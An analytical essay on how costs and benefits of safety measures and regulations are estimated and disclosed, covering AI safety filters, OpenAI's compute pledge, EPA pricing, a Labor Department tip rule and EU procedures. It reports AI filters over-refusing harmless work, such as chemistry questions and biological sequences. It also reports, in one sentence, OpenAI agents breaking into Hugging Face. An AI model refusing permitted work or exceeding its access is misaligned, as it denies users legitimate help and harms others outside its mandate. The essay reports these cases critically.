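Critics of such calculations object, with some reason, that a large enough loss multiplied by a guessed probability can justify anything. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so a safety measure costing $200 million a year would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of extinction by one in 17 million. Nobody can tell whether an audit cuts the risk by that much. It might even raise the risk by as much, for example by pushing work towards less careful developers.

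One reply is that the method can also reject spending. In a third of Jones's simulations, the best amount to spend was zero, and correcting the units would increase that share. A large possible loss doesn't justify a measure unless the measure reduces the risk by enough to cover its cost. Leaving the benefit out also involves a guess, since an opponent who calls the tests a waste of $200 million has assumed that they cut the risk by less than the break-even amount.

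The reply works when there is some evidence about how much a measure reduces the risk. If tests regularly catch dangerous faults that developers then fix, people can argue sensibly about whether the tests remove a fifth of the danger. When the required reduction in risk is one in 17 million, the critics are right that the calculation can't settle anything, and a supporter needs evidence that the measure helps at all.

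Economists' answers also depend heavily on their assumptions. In a model of whether to develop AI at all, Jones (2025) found that society should accept up to a 33 per cent risk of extinction in exchange for faster growth. The figure fell to 2 per cent or less when he assumed that extra consumption loses its value more quickly as people get richer. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, put the limit at 0.28 per cent in their main case, even though they assumed that AI would raise growth to 30 per cent a year. Someone who quotes only one of these limits is choosing among estimates that differ more than a hundredfold. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) questions a premise of this research, that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, and argues that economists should examine its incentives to help or harm.

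### The UK's 2023 assessment

Official assessments more often leave the benefit blank. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) compared three ways of regulating AI with doing nothing. These are its best estimates over ten years, in millions of pounds:

| Option | Priced costs | Priced benefits | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
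| 1. Existing regulators follow voluntary principles | 203.4 | 35.9 | −167.6 |
| 2. Regulators must consider the principles, with central support | 387.0 | 35.9 | −351.1 |
| 3. A new AI regulator enforces rules like the draft EU AI Act | 7,566.7 | 56.7 | −7,510.1 |

Ministers preferred option 2, although option 1 had a better total and doing nothing had the best. It is a mistake to quote −£167.6 million as the result for the government's plan, because that figure comes from a different row.

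The only benefit given a money value was the extra profit AI companies would make if the public trusted AI more. Reduced harm to consumers was not given one, although preventing harm was a main reason for regulating. Better-informed choices, higher-quality systems, clearer rules for business and new markets in services such as AI auditing were not given one either. California's assessment similarly put a money value only on avoided cybercrime.

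Even the benefit that officials did price was largely guesswork. Experts estimated that options 1 and 2 would each raise trust by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Officials multiplied this by four numbers: the share of risks that AI rules could affect, a figure from a study of online shopping, the AI industry's revenue and a 10 per cent profit margin. This gave £2.7 million in 2023, and increased data sharing added £0.1 million.

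The cost estimates were no better supported. Officials assumed that under option 2, 80 per cent of AI companies and 10 per cent of businesses using AI would act on the principles, and that each would pay a tenth of what it would pay under option 3. Beside each figure, the department wrote that it had "no evidence to support this estimate". It still put a monetary value on the costs but not on reduced harm, so it treated the two sides differently. But because it published its confidence ratings and listed the missing benefits, this difference is weak evidence of concealment.

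Break-even analysis makes the totals more useful. Spread over ten years, the £351.1 million shortfall is roughly £40 million a year, so option 2 is worthwhile if its unpriced benefits exceed that amount. The department described one such benefit, a reduction in workplace discrimination. If AI caused 1 per cent of this discrimination and regulation cut that share by a tenth, the gain would be roughly £100 million. This would cover the shortfall more than twice over if it were a yearly gain, but less than a third of it if it were a one-off. The department couldn't say what period the figure covered because the study it relied on was no longer available online, and it left the figure out of its total.

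The same method applies to option 3, which would cost about £850 million a year more than option 2 after counting the priced benefits. The department expected option 3 to reduce harm more, but rejected it as too burdensome. Rejecting it makes sense if the extra protection is worth less than £850 million a year. Ministers implicitly made that judgement, but the assessment doesn't express it in money.

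### The EPA's blank category

Nobody had a good estimate of the benefits missing from the UK assessment. In January 2026, the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, although it had estimates of them. The change first appeared in a rule on gas-burning turbines. According to an agency email quoted in The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026), the change would apply to every proposal from the EPA's air office, including the repeal of limits on power plants' greenhouse gases.

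The EPA's main objection was that single dollar figures looked too precise. It also questioned whether to count benefits where the air already meets national standards, and whether a rule aimed at one pollutant should get credit for reducing another. A spokesperson told Axios (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026) that declining to price health effects didn't mean ignoring them. The agency promised to resume pricing them once its models were rigorous enough, but gave no date.

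In *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) reject each of these reasons. Both work at Resources for the Future, a research institute. Hubbell led the EPA team that developed the agency's software for estimating these benefits, so he is partly defending his own work. They write that the EPA had published ranges as well as single figures for decades, and that outside scientific panels repeatedly supported its methods. They also cite evidence that fine particles remain deadly below the national standards. Some studies find that each additional unit of pollution does more harm at low levels, so uncertainty about the harm at those levels could mean the old estimates were too low.

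Their most useful objection is that the EPA's analysis has only six lines on cost uncertainty, with no numbers. The analysis supports this objection. The EPA (2026) forecast the rule's effects from 221 turbines built between 2020 and 2024, and warned that this sample might not be representative and might miss growing demand from data centres. It expected 44 new turbines a year, only three of which would cost more because of the rule, so a few more affected turbines could change the total considerably. The EPA called these limits a notable source of uncertainty for both benefits and costs, but it stopped putting a dollar value on the benefits while still doing so for the costs. Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments* gives the resulting cost to industry as about $22.6 million a year.

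The EPA's appeal to uncertainty has some force for the turbine rule but very little for the tighter standard for fine particles. In 2024 the agency estimated that the particle standard would bring net benefits of $22 billion to $46 billion in 2032, against compliance costs of $590 million. Even at the lower figure, the benefits could be overstated almost fortyfold and they would still exceed the costs. For the turbine rule, according to *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air*, a 2024 analysis put the health benefits at $27 million to $92 million a year. That analysis came before the final rule, so a reader can't simply subtract $22.6 million from its figures, but a modest error could plausibly change whether the benefits exceed the costs.

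The motive is harder to judge. The EPA pointed out that some rules under President Biden also put no dollar value on their benefits. Hubbell replied that those were individual cases. Jeff Holmstead, who ran the EPA's air office under George W. Bush, told Axios that dollar values for benefits had recently served mostly to win support for rules. He didn't expect the change to alter any decision, but thought it might take an argument away from the agency's critics. Critics would need that argument most when the EPA repeals a rule, because the lost health benefits are often the largest cost of a repeal. When the agency adopts a new rule, leaving out the dollar value of the benefits makes its own rule look worse.

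## Checking what developers say their safety measures cost

Since developers choose which costs of a safeguard to count and whether to publish them, it helps to know what a full account would contain. For a filter that screens requests to an AI model, it would give:

- the extra computing, and the model whose running cost it is compared with
- the delay before an answer starts and finishes
- the share of harmless requests refused, and what kind of users sent them
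- any loss of quality in the answers that get through
- the staff time spent building and running the filter
- the revenue postponed or lost if the filter held up a release
- the other safeguards the developer considered, with their costs, and why it rejected them

Anthropic has published detailed figures for computing and refusals, and OpenAI has published a rougher figure for computing. Comparable figures from Google DeepMind and Meta are harder to find, though either company may have published some.

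### Two generations of one filter

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are AI models that monitor exchanges with its Claude models and stop those that seem to seek help with, for example, chemical weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, reported that the first version added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1 per cent extra computing for the next version and a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, which it calls "an 87% drop". Anthropic measured the two versions differently, so comparing the figures requires checking the methods first.

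The 23.7 per cent figure is an estimate based on list prices. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and counted the tokens, the fragments of text that models process and developers charge for. The average request had 19,323 tokens and the average answer had 607. The researchers applied Anthropic's list prices for the protected model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smaller model from which they had built the filters.

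Anthropic measured refusals on 5,000 random conversations from free and paying Claude.ai users. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that the rise was not statistically significant, so the data are compatible with no increase.

An average over all users can also hide a heavy burden on a few. This filter targeted chemical weapons, but it wrongly blocked 26.05 per cent of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems. It might block a working chemist's questions far more often than 0.38 per cent of the time.

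Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested the new version in a shadow deployment, in which a filter judges real requests but doesn't act on its verdicts. It ran on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. They also published figures for the earlier designs:

| Design | Computing used by the filter (first generation = 100) | Production requests refused |
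|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The 87 per cent drop is from 0.38 to 0.05. But the table gives the first generation a refusal rate of 0.073 per cent, and measured from that, the drop is only 32 per cent. The 0.38 figure is the increase in refusals over the unprotected model, measured on a small sample, and Anthropic had said it might be due to chance. Changes in the traffic or the filter may explain why the two figures for the first generation differ so much.

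The final version also refuses more requests than the two designs before it. Anthropic accepted a rise in the refusal rate from 0.036 to 0.050 per cent in return for cutting the filter's computing by almost seven eighths. The trade looks sensible, but someone who reads only the summary would not know about it.

Cunningham and colleagues advertise a 40-fold cut in computing. They compare their system with the design in their table that used the most computing, one and a half times as much as the first generation. Compared with the first generation, the cut is about 29-fold.

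The 3.5 in the table means that the new filter uses 3.5 per cent as much computing as the first one, not that it adds 3.5 per cent to the cost of running the model. If the first filter added 23.7 per cent to that cost, the new one adds about 0.8 per cent, which fits Anthropic's "roughly 1%".

However, Anthropic says the 1 per cent overhead holds if the filter is applied to traffic for Claude Opus 4.0, whereas the 0.05 per cent refusal rate comes from Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.0's list price was five times Sonnet 4.5's. If the filter costs the same per request on both, a 1 per cent overhead on Opus could be as much as 5 per cent on Sonnet. List prices are only a rough guide to what a developer spends, but the two headline figures clearly don't describe the same product.

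Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05 per cent as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. Some of those queries may have deserved refusal, so the filter may refuse harmless queries less often than Anthropic claims.

Anthropic published the paper itself, so none of this suggests concealment. The paper also covers the last item in a full account better than most, because it gives costs for designs that Anthropic improved on.

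An outside test shows how much refusal rates depend on the requests. In *BioFirewall* (2026), Claude models screened biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37.6 per cent of the harmless sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 with 6.6 per cent, and Claude Haiku 4.5 with none. These rates are consistent with the 0.05 per cent, because very few ordinary users send biological sequences, and a model may refuse because of its training rather than a separate filter. But a laboratory choosing a model should ask for a refusal rate on its own kind of work.

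### What one overhead looks like in other units

Readers can use the token counts to convert the 23.7 per cent into money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, and Claude 3.5 Haiku cost $0.80 per million read. At those prices, the average exchange costs 6.7 cents without the filter, and the filter adds 1.6 cents.

The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $12.65 billion on operations in 2025, including $7.33 billion on computing. The last two rows of this table use these figures to express the filter's cost as a share of a budget. They are only an illustration, because they assume that half the computing served customers and that the filter covered every request all year, and neither is known to be true.

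| Way of stating the same overhead | Figure |
|---|---|
| Added to the cost of running the model | 23.7% |
| Share of the combined cost of model and filter | 19.2% |
| Cost per average request | 1.6 cents |
| Cost per million requests | about $16,000 |
| Cost per year, on the assumptions above | about $700 million |
| Share of all operating expenses, on the same assumptions | 5.6% |

An opponent of mandatory filters would probably cite the $700 million, and a supporter the 1.6 cents. Either side can restate refusal rates in the same way. A rate of 0.05 per cent is one request in 2,000, but it is also 5,000 refusals a day for a service that handles 10 million daily requests.

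The percentage also changes with the length of requests. Developers charge more per token for text a model writes than for text it reads. This filter mostly reads, so it adds a larger percentage to the bill when people paste in long documents and get short answers. For a request and an answer of 500 tokens each, the same filter at the same prices adds about 9 per cent. A business whose customers ask short questions would overestimate its costs if it relied on the 23.7 per cent figure.

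OpenAI reports safety compute as a share of the total, whereas Anthropic's 23.7 per cent is what its first filter added to all other compute. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI says that "safety reasoning", in which one model works through a written policy to judge content, had taken as much as 16 per cent of total compute in some recent launches. That is equivalent to adding 19 per cent to all other compute. Anthropic's first filter took 19.2 per cent of its own total. The two peak figures are fairly close once both use the same unit, though they may not cover the same kinds of work.

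The 16 per cent is also a maximum. OpenAI doesn't name the launches or give an average, and it says that it often starts with stricter policies and relatively large amounts of computing, then adjusts as it learns more. Applying 16 per cent to a whole year would therefore probably give too high an estimate. The company acknowledges that the method can be slow, but doesn't say how long it takes, and says that it sometimes runs the check in the background so that users don't have to wait.

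### When a developer reports only its best variant

A developer that builds several versions of a safeguard can publish figures only for the one that did best. The clearest evidence of how this affects results comes from tests of capability. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine a public ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that a handful of developers could test several variants privately on the site and publish only the winner. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points.

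Part of such a gain is luck. Every score contains some random error, and in the highest of 20 scores that error was probably favourable. The ranking's operators replied that variants differ in quality, so the best one's high score may not be an accident, and that private tests help developers release the version people prefer. This is a fair defence of testing many variants, but it doesn't justify using the same votes both to choose the winner and to report its score, because the luck that helped it win also raises the reported score. Scoring the winner only on new votes cast after its release would remove this bias.

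The same thing can happen with refusal rates. Suppose a developer builds 20 equally good filters, each of which would refuse 0.4 per cent of harmless requests in the long run, and tests each one on a separate random sample of 5,000 harmless requests. The average filter will refuse 20 of them, but the luckiest will refuse only about 12. If the developer publishes that result, readers will see a rate of 0.24 per cent for a filter that will refuse 0.4 per cent once it is in use. The developer has not fabricated the figure and may not realise that it is too low.

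A reader can ask how many versions the developer tried, and whether it measured the chosen one again on new traffic. Sharma and colleagues did reasonably well on the second question, because they set their filter's sensitivity using other collections of conversations before measuring refusals on Claude.ai. Cunningham and colleagues published two designs with lower refusal rates than the one they recommended, so they didn't report only the lowest rate. They may have tried other designs and left them out, as most researchers do.

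### A pledge of 20 per cent

Developers also describe their commitment to safety as a share of their resources. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, Superalignment, to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported in Fortune that six people familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to that share. Managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. OpenAI didn't respond to his request for comment. In April 2026, Tech Brew cited a New Yorker report that the team got only about 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

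The pledge's wording left almost every part of the calculation open to dispute. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 to 2 per cent for three years and the rest in the fourth. On that last reading, the New Yorker's figure was compatible with the pledge until OpenAI dissolved the team. OpenAI later told US senators that it had committed at least 20 per cent to AI safety, without limiting this to one team. If work on filters and on testing new products also counts, the company could have met the pledge while giving the Superalignment team less than 20 per cent.

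Even on a generous reading of the period, the pledge shrinks as a share of OpenAI's computing as the company's capacity grows, because it was a fifth of the computing secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, the pledge is worth 20 units, or an average of five a year over four years. If yearly capacity grows to 1,000 units, five units are 0.5 per cent of it. Reporting that OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing to safety would then overstate the share by a factor of 40.

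The reports that OpenAI fell short rest on anonymous sources, but there were six of them, and Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. This is good evidence about the team but weaker evidence about OpenAI's total spending on safety. To check that total, outsiders would need the company to publish a yearly figure and define what it includes.

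The draft prospectus for Anthropic's share offering doesn't disclose what the company has spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. But Anthropic wrote in a blog post that, in a sample week in July 2026, safety received 6 per cent of its research and development computing and 12 per cent of the part used for AI-driven research. A supporter can therefore quote a figure for that week twice as high as the one a critic quotes.

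Both percentages exclude the computing used to serve customers. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. If half of that went to research and the July week was typical, safety research used about $270 million of computing in six months, or 3 per cent of the total. A reader would still need to know how Anthropic chose the week and what it counted as safety.

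Outsiders sometimes try to estimate developers' safety effort from what they publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* finds a strong downward trend in the safety share of Anthropic's output, but suggests this may be simply because the people who build products such as Claude Code have started to publish more. Paper counts measure what a company chose to release, which can follow a very different trend from what it spends.

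### Pauses without a price

Stopping development may be the most expensive safety measure a developer can take, and developers have said little about what it costs. Anthropic had promised to stop if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise for cases where it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic explains its reasoning in *When AI builds itself*, published that June. According to The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude*, the argument is that one company could pause more easily than several could together, but this would mainly give others the lead, and the world could end up less safe if they were less careful. A meaningful pause would need several leading developers in more than one country to stop on the same terms.

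The argument against pausing alone may be right, but it depends on quantities that someone would have to estimate. If rivals racing ahead add back nine tenths of the risk that one developer's pause removes, the pause achieves little for its cost, but if they add back only one tenth, the argument fails. The conclusion also suits Anthropic's business, so readers have reason to ask for the company's estimates of how rivals would respond and what a pause would cost it.

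Anthropic probably has some idea of what its safety measures cost. It tells investors in its draft prospectus that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi reads the public version as playing down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety, and notes that the company won't slow down alone. A prospectus has to attract investors, so its tone is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do in an emergency.

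Developers delayed training or releases several times in 2026. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and tightened its security after a swarm of its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). The Los Angeles Times reported in September that OpenAI was holding back a new model after poor results in safety evaluations. Anthropic disclosed in its public prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express.

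The companies gave lengths of time or reasons for these decisions but apparently no cost in money. A Fortune headline of 7 August said the Hugging Face affair was "costing OpenAI millions", but it called the affair a public-relations crisis. Adding the damage from an incident to the cost of the pause that follows would overstate the cost of the safety measure. In a prospectus passage quoted by The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, Anthropic warns that it may have to withdraw, retrain or modify models "at significant expense", but the passage gives no amount.

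An outsider estimating the cost of a pause has to decide whether the developer lost revenue or only received it later. Suppose a two-week pause delays a model that would earn $100 million a week for a year. If customers wait, the developer receives the same $5.2 billion two weeks late, which costs it about $20 million at an annual interest rate of 10 per cent. If a rival's model will make this one obsolete on a fixed date, the developer loses two weeks of sales, or $200 million. Some of the delay might also have happened anyway, since a company whose systems have just attacked another firm has repairs to make. If chips freed by the pause did other work, their cost shouldn't count in full.

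### What the transparency indices found, and why developers stay silent

Researchers have scored AI developers on disclosure since 2023. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports an average score of 37 out of 100 for the first edition. The average rose to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40 in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Some of the fall may reflect the new questions and companies that the index added in 2025.

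The 2025 edition found that companies tend to disclose their evaluation results but say much less about their methods, and that limited reproducibility and outside involvement remain problems. Anyone checking a figure for safety overhead faces the same problems. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one.

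The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades developers on safety more broadly, including their governance and their plans for dangerous capabilities. No company got better than a C+ in the December 2025 edition. Neither index directly measures whether a developer discloses what its safeguards cost, so a company could score well on both without ever publishing a refusal rate.

Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some information. Sharma and colleagues say in a footnote that they left out certain details of their method "to preserve system security". Security is a good reason to withhold exactly what triggers a filter, and a refusal rate for each narrow topic might also help someone probe for gaps. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the filter's total cost, from which an attacker could learn almost nothing.

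Trade secrecy applies mainly to costs stated in money. If a developer revealed that its filter cost 1.6 cents a request and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model, a competitor could divide the first figure by the second and learn that the model costs about 6.7 cents a request to run. Sharma and colleagues avoided this by using public list prices. A developer can also protect the secret by publishing only a percentage or a range. A developer that cites competition can therefore reasonably refuse to publish its costs in dollars, but it would need another reason for refusing to give a percentage.

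## Finding estimates that were withheld or never made

When an impact assessment omits an expected estimate, a reader has to find out whether someone withheld it or nobody made it. A request for documents can recover a withheld estimate. If nobody made one, an outsider can only make a rough estimate and challenge the publisher to improve on it.

### Signs that an estimate is missing

When an agency says it cannot quantify an effect, others can test that claim by trying to do so from public data. If a university or think tank produces an estimate, then one was possible, though the outside figure may be poor and doesn't show that the agency had its own. The outside figure is stronger evidence when the agency has published similar estimates before, as the EPA had for air pollution.

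Another sign is a draft that is longer than the published version, especially if the published version omits an entire category of effects and its tables. The difference in length alone means little, because editors cut documents for many reasons.

Governments also exempt proposals from assessment on grounds of urgency. Usually nobody made a full estimate in these cases, so the question is whether the deadline was real. It is real if, for example, a law expires in March, but may not be if a minister only wants to act by then.

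### The tip-pooling proposal

American employers may pay waiters as little as $2.13 an hour in cash if tips bring their pay up to the federal minimum wage of $7.25. A 2011 regulation barred employers from sharing waiters' tips with cooks and dishwashers. On 5 December 2017 the US Labor Department proposed lifting this restriction for employers who pay the full minimum wage in cash. Those employers could then have given the tips to kitchen staff or kept them.

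In its proposal, the Department of Labor estimated that reading the rule would cost 281,928 restaurants and bars a total of $3.4 million, but it gave no figure for how much waiters and bartenders stood to lose, which they needed to know. The department wrote that the benefits and transfers "have not been quantified" and asked the public for data. It also called an estimate of the transfers "too speculative at this stage".

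A week later, the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, published an estimate in *Employers would pocket $5.8 billion of workers' tips* (2017). The institute started from $36.4 billion in yearly tips and calculated that employers could legally take about 72 per cent of that, after raising cash wages to the minimum. It assumed they would take whatever a worker earned above the pay of similar workers in jobs without tips, since the worker would have no better job to leave for. After adjusting for state laws and court rulings, it estimated that employers would take $5.8 billion a year.

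The institute's estimates ranged from $523 million to $13.2 billion. The low end is the loss if employers take only about the share of pay that they already withhold illegally from low-wage workers, and the high end is the loss if they take everything the rule allows. The Economic Policy Institute's *Correction—Employers would pocket $5.8 billion in workers' tips* reports that the institute lowered its first figure from $6.1 billion after finding that it had missed protective laws in two states. The estimate was therefore good evidence that the department could have published a range, but weak evidence of the true loss.

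The department had made estimates. In February, Bloomberg Law's *Labor Dept. Ditches Data Showing Bosses Could Skim Waiters' Tips* (2018) reported, citing four current and former employees, that the department's leaders had removed an internal analysis showing that workers could lose billions of dollars. A summary in OnLabor's *Today's News & Commentary* (2018) adds that the department had revised some assumptions after seeing the first result but still found a loss. In March, Bloomberg Law's *Mulvaney, Acosta Override Regulatory Office to Hide Tips Rule Data* (2018) reported that the White House budget director had overruled the head of OIRA, the office that reviews federal rules. This let the department publish the proposal without data showing that businesses could take $640 million.

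Two days after that story, Congress barred employers from keeping tips. The labor secretary had suggested such a law at a hearing earlier that month. The Department of Labor withdrew its 2017 proposal in *Tip Regulations Under the Fair Labor Standards Act (FLSA)* (2019).

### What the Inspector General found

The Department of Labor's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, had access to emails, drafts and staff. Its report, *DOL Did Not Demonstrate It Followed a Sound Process* (2020), confirms that economists in the department's policy office, outside contractors and economists at OIRA all estimated the rule's effects. The policy office calculated the largest possible transfer of tips, then a second figure that allowed for labour market forces. Staff revised the data and calculations several times, but the department's leaders decided that the results still didn't reflect what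 employers would do.

The Justice Department's Office of the Solicitor General, which represents the government in the Supreme Court, had pressed for the rule because of two pending cases. Labor Department staff had first preferred a preliminary notice, partly because it would not require an economic estimate, but the Solicitor General's office insisted on a full proposal. The office then called the draft analysis "significantly flawed" and said it ignored or failed to quantify several real-world issues. After receiving these comments, the Labor Department left out the transfer estimates.

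Staff told the Inspector General that they had felt pressured to issue the proposal and that managers had told them not to document the decisions they received. One recalled an order from the acting head of the division responsible for the rule: "I was instructed not to write things down". When investigators find no written reason for a missing estimate, it may only be because someone discouraged staff from recording one.

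The Inspector General also found that several drafts sent to OIRA contained information that the published proposal lacked. Executive Order 12866 requires an agency to identify such changes for the public after publication. The department said it didn't do this for any of its rules, so the omission is weaker evidence about the tip proposal in particular, but readers of the department's other rules aren't told what changed either.

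These figures from the dispute measure different things:

| Figure | Origin | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $3.4 million | Published 2017 proposal | Time businesses spend reading the rule |
| Billions of dollars | Internal analysis, according to Bloomberg Law | Tips workers could lose |
| $640 million | Internal estimate, according to Bloomberg Law | Tips businesses could take |
| $5.8 billion a year | Economic Policy Institute | Tips employers would keep |
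| $107 million | 2019 proposal | First-year tips moving from waiters to kitchen staff |

For the last figure, the department assumed that the true transfer lay between zero and $213.4 million and took the midpoint. It told the Inspector General that its 2017 work had informed this estimate. The transfer was easier to estimate in 2019 because employers could no longer keep the tips themselves. But the department could have used the same method in 2017, and federal guidance already advised agencies to present a range when they were uncertain.

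### Whether uncertainty explains the omission

The department said this was because its leaders lacked confidence in the data. If so, it should have held its other figures to the same standard.

The published reading cost assumes that a pay specialist would need 15 minutes per restaurant. Staff had first assumed one hour of a manager's time, which the Inspector General says gave a total of $10.6 million (the inputs it lists multiply to about $10.1 million). The department's policy office warned that the cost seemed low and that implementing a new rule normally takes more than an hour. The division kept the 15 minutes, saying this was consistent with its other rules, but gave the Inspector General no documents or data to support either assumption. The department published this weakly supported estimate even though it withheld others because their support was too weak.

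In its public response, the Department of Labor (2020) said that it had complied with the White House's requirements and its own procedures, and that deliberation was an important part of writing rules. The division accepted four of the Inspector General's five recommendations. It rejected the recommendation about identifying changes because OIRA supplies the earlier drafts on request. The Inspector General replied that the agency has its own separate duty.

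The watchdog expressly did not decide whether the excluded analysis was the right one to publish, and the Solicitor General's criticisms may have been correct. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Forced Labor Agency to Issue Flawed Tips Rule* (2020) says the Solicitor General's office urged the department to "bury" the analysis. But the watchdog's report describes the office's criticism and the department's later decision, not an instruction to hide a result.

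The record establishes that the department knew of unfavourable estimates and told the public it lacked the data to make one, which is strong evidence of selective disclosure. The motive is less certain. In *DOL scrubs economic analysis*, Shierholz, of the Economic Policy Institute, accuses the administration of hiding harm to workers. An official who distrusted the numbers might also have wanted to leave them out, but could have published them with the objections attached.

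The Economic Policy Institute made a similar charge about another Labor Department proposal. Its *Workers will lose more than $700 million annually under proposed DOL rule* argues that the administration could have quantified the effect despite claiming otherwise, because the institute did so with a simple method. Without internal records like those in the tip case, such an argument shows that an estimate was feasible, but not whether the department had made one.

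### European proposals without impact assessments

The European Commission sometimes skips an impact assessment. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (November 2025) found maladministration in three cases. They concerned companies' duties to check for harm to the environment and human rights, measures against migrant smuggling, and farm policy. None concerned AI. The proposal on companies' duties was part of a package called Omnibus I, which is separate from the later Digital Omnibus that changed the AI Act.

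The Commission called all of these proposals urgent, citing Europe's competitiveness for the company rules, operational needs and political commitments for the smuggling rules, and widespread protests for the farm rules. Its guidelines allow exemptions for urgency but don't define it. The Ombudsman objected that any situation could qualify if the Commission's political leaders decided it did. She also found that the Commission had failed to keep proper records of the exemptions. For the company rules, the Commission gave its departments less than 24 hours over a weekend to comment on the draft.

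When the Commission skips an impact assessment, it is supposed to publish an analytical document with its evidence within three months. According to the complainants in the farm case, the document appeared more than nine months after the proposal and seven months after legislators adopted it.

The Commission replied that its guidelines are not legally binding and expressly allow exceptions, and that it had gathered the relevant evidence and consulted the people affected. The farm proposal went from publication to adoption in two months, so there may not have been time for a full assessment, but that doesn't explain why a shorter document took nine months.

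These findings concern procedure and don't show that the Commission had unfavourable estimates and hid them. The complainants alleged that the Commission chose its evidence one-sidedly. They said that the document on company duties mostly described what business associations had asked for, and that the farm document concentrated on farmers' paperwork. The Ombudsman agreed that the Commission had not sought a broad and balanced range of views in those two cases.

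The European Ombudsman was not satisfied when she closed the cases on 23 June 2026. Her *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) welcomes the Commission's promise to record exemptions and publish the reasons for them. But the promise seems to cover only requests from departments, and in these cases the requests came from the top of the Commission. The Commission's new criteria for urgency also include "political context", which the Ombudsman considers too vague. She will monitor what the Commission does after it revises its guidelines.

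A reader who finds no Commission assessment should still check whether the European Parliament made its own. In the smuggling case, the complainants pointed out that Parliament had commissioned substitute assessments.

### The changes to the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. In *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), it claims the package will save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. This figure covers the whole package, including changes to data and cybersecurity rules, so it is a mistake to quote it as the saving from amending the AI Act.

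The announcement adds that European Business Wallets, a separate measure, could save another €150 billion a year. The European Commission's *Digital Package* says this depends on every company using them. Adding the two figures would give a total made up almost entirely of savings unrelated to the AI Act.

A Council of the European Union presentation refers readers to one document for all the supporting analysis, the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). The Council received it the day after the announcement, much sooner than legislators received the farm document. It is the place to look for the AI Act's share of the savings, the baseline behind that share and any estimate of the protection people would lose.

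Many of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and now start 16 months later. Until then, a job applicant assessed by a high-risk system will not have the protection those duties would have given. This makes it hard to accept that the changes take nothing from the people the rules protect, as the announcement implies when it promises to uphold Europe's "highest standards of fundamental rights, data protection, safety, and fairness".

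Renda and colleagues forecast costs of €726 million a year for high-risk systems, which allows a rough estimate of what a delay would save. If all of that cost fell on duties postponed by 16 months, the delay would save about €970 million. It would be worthwhile only if the harm those duties would have prevented in that time was worth less than the savings. Firms that have already spent money on preparation would save less.

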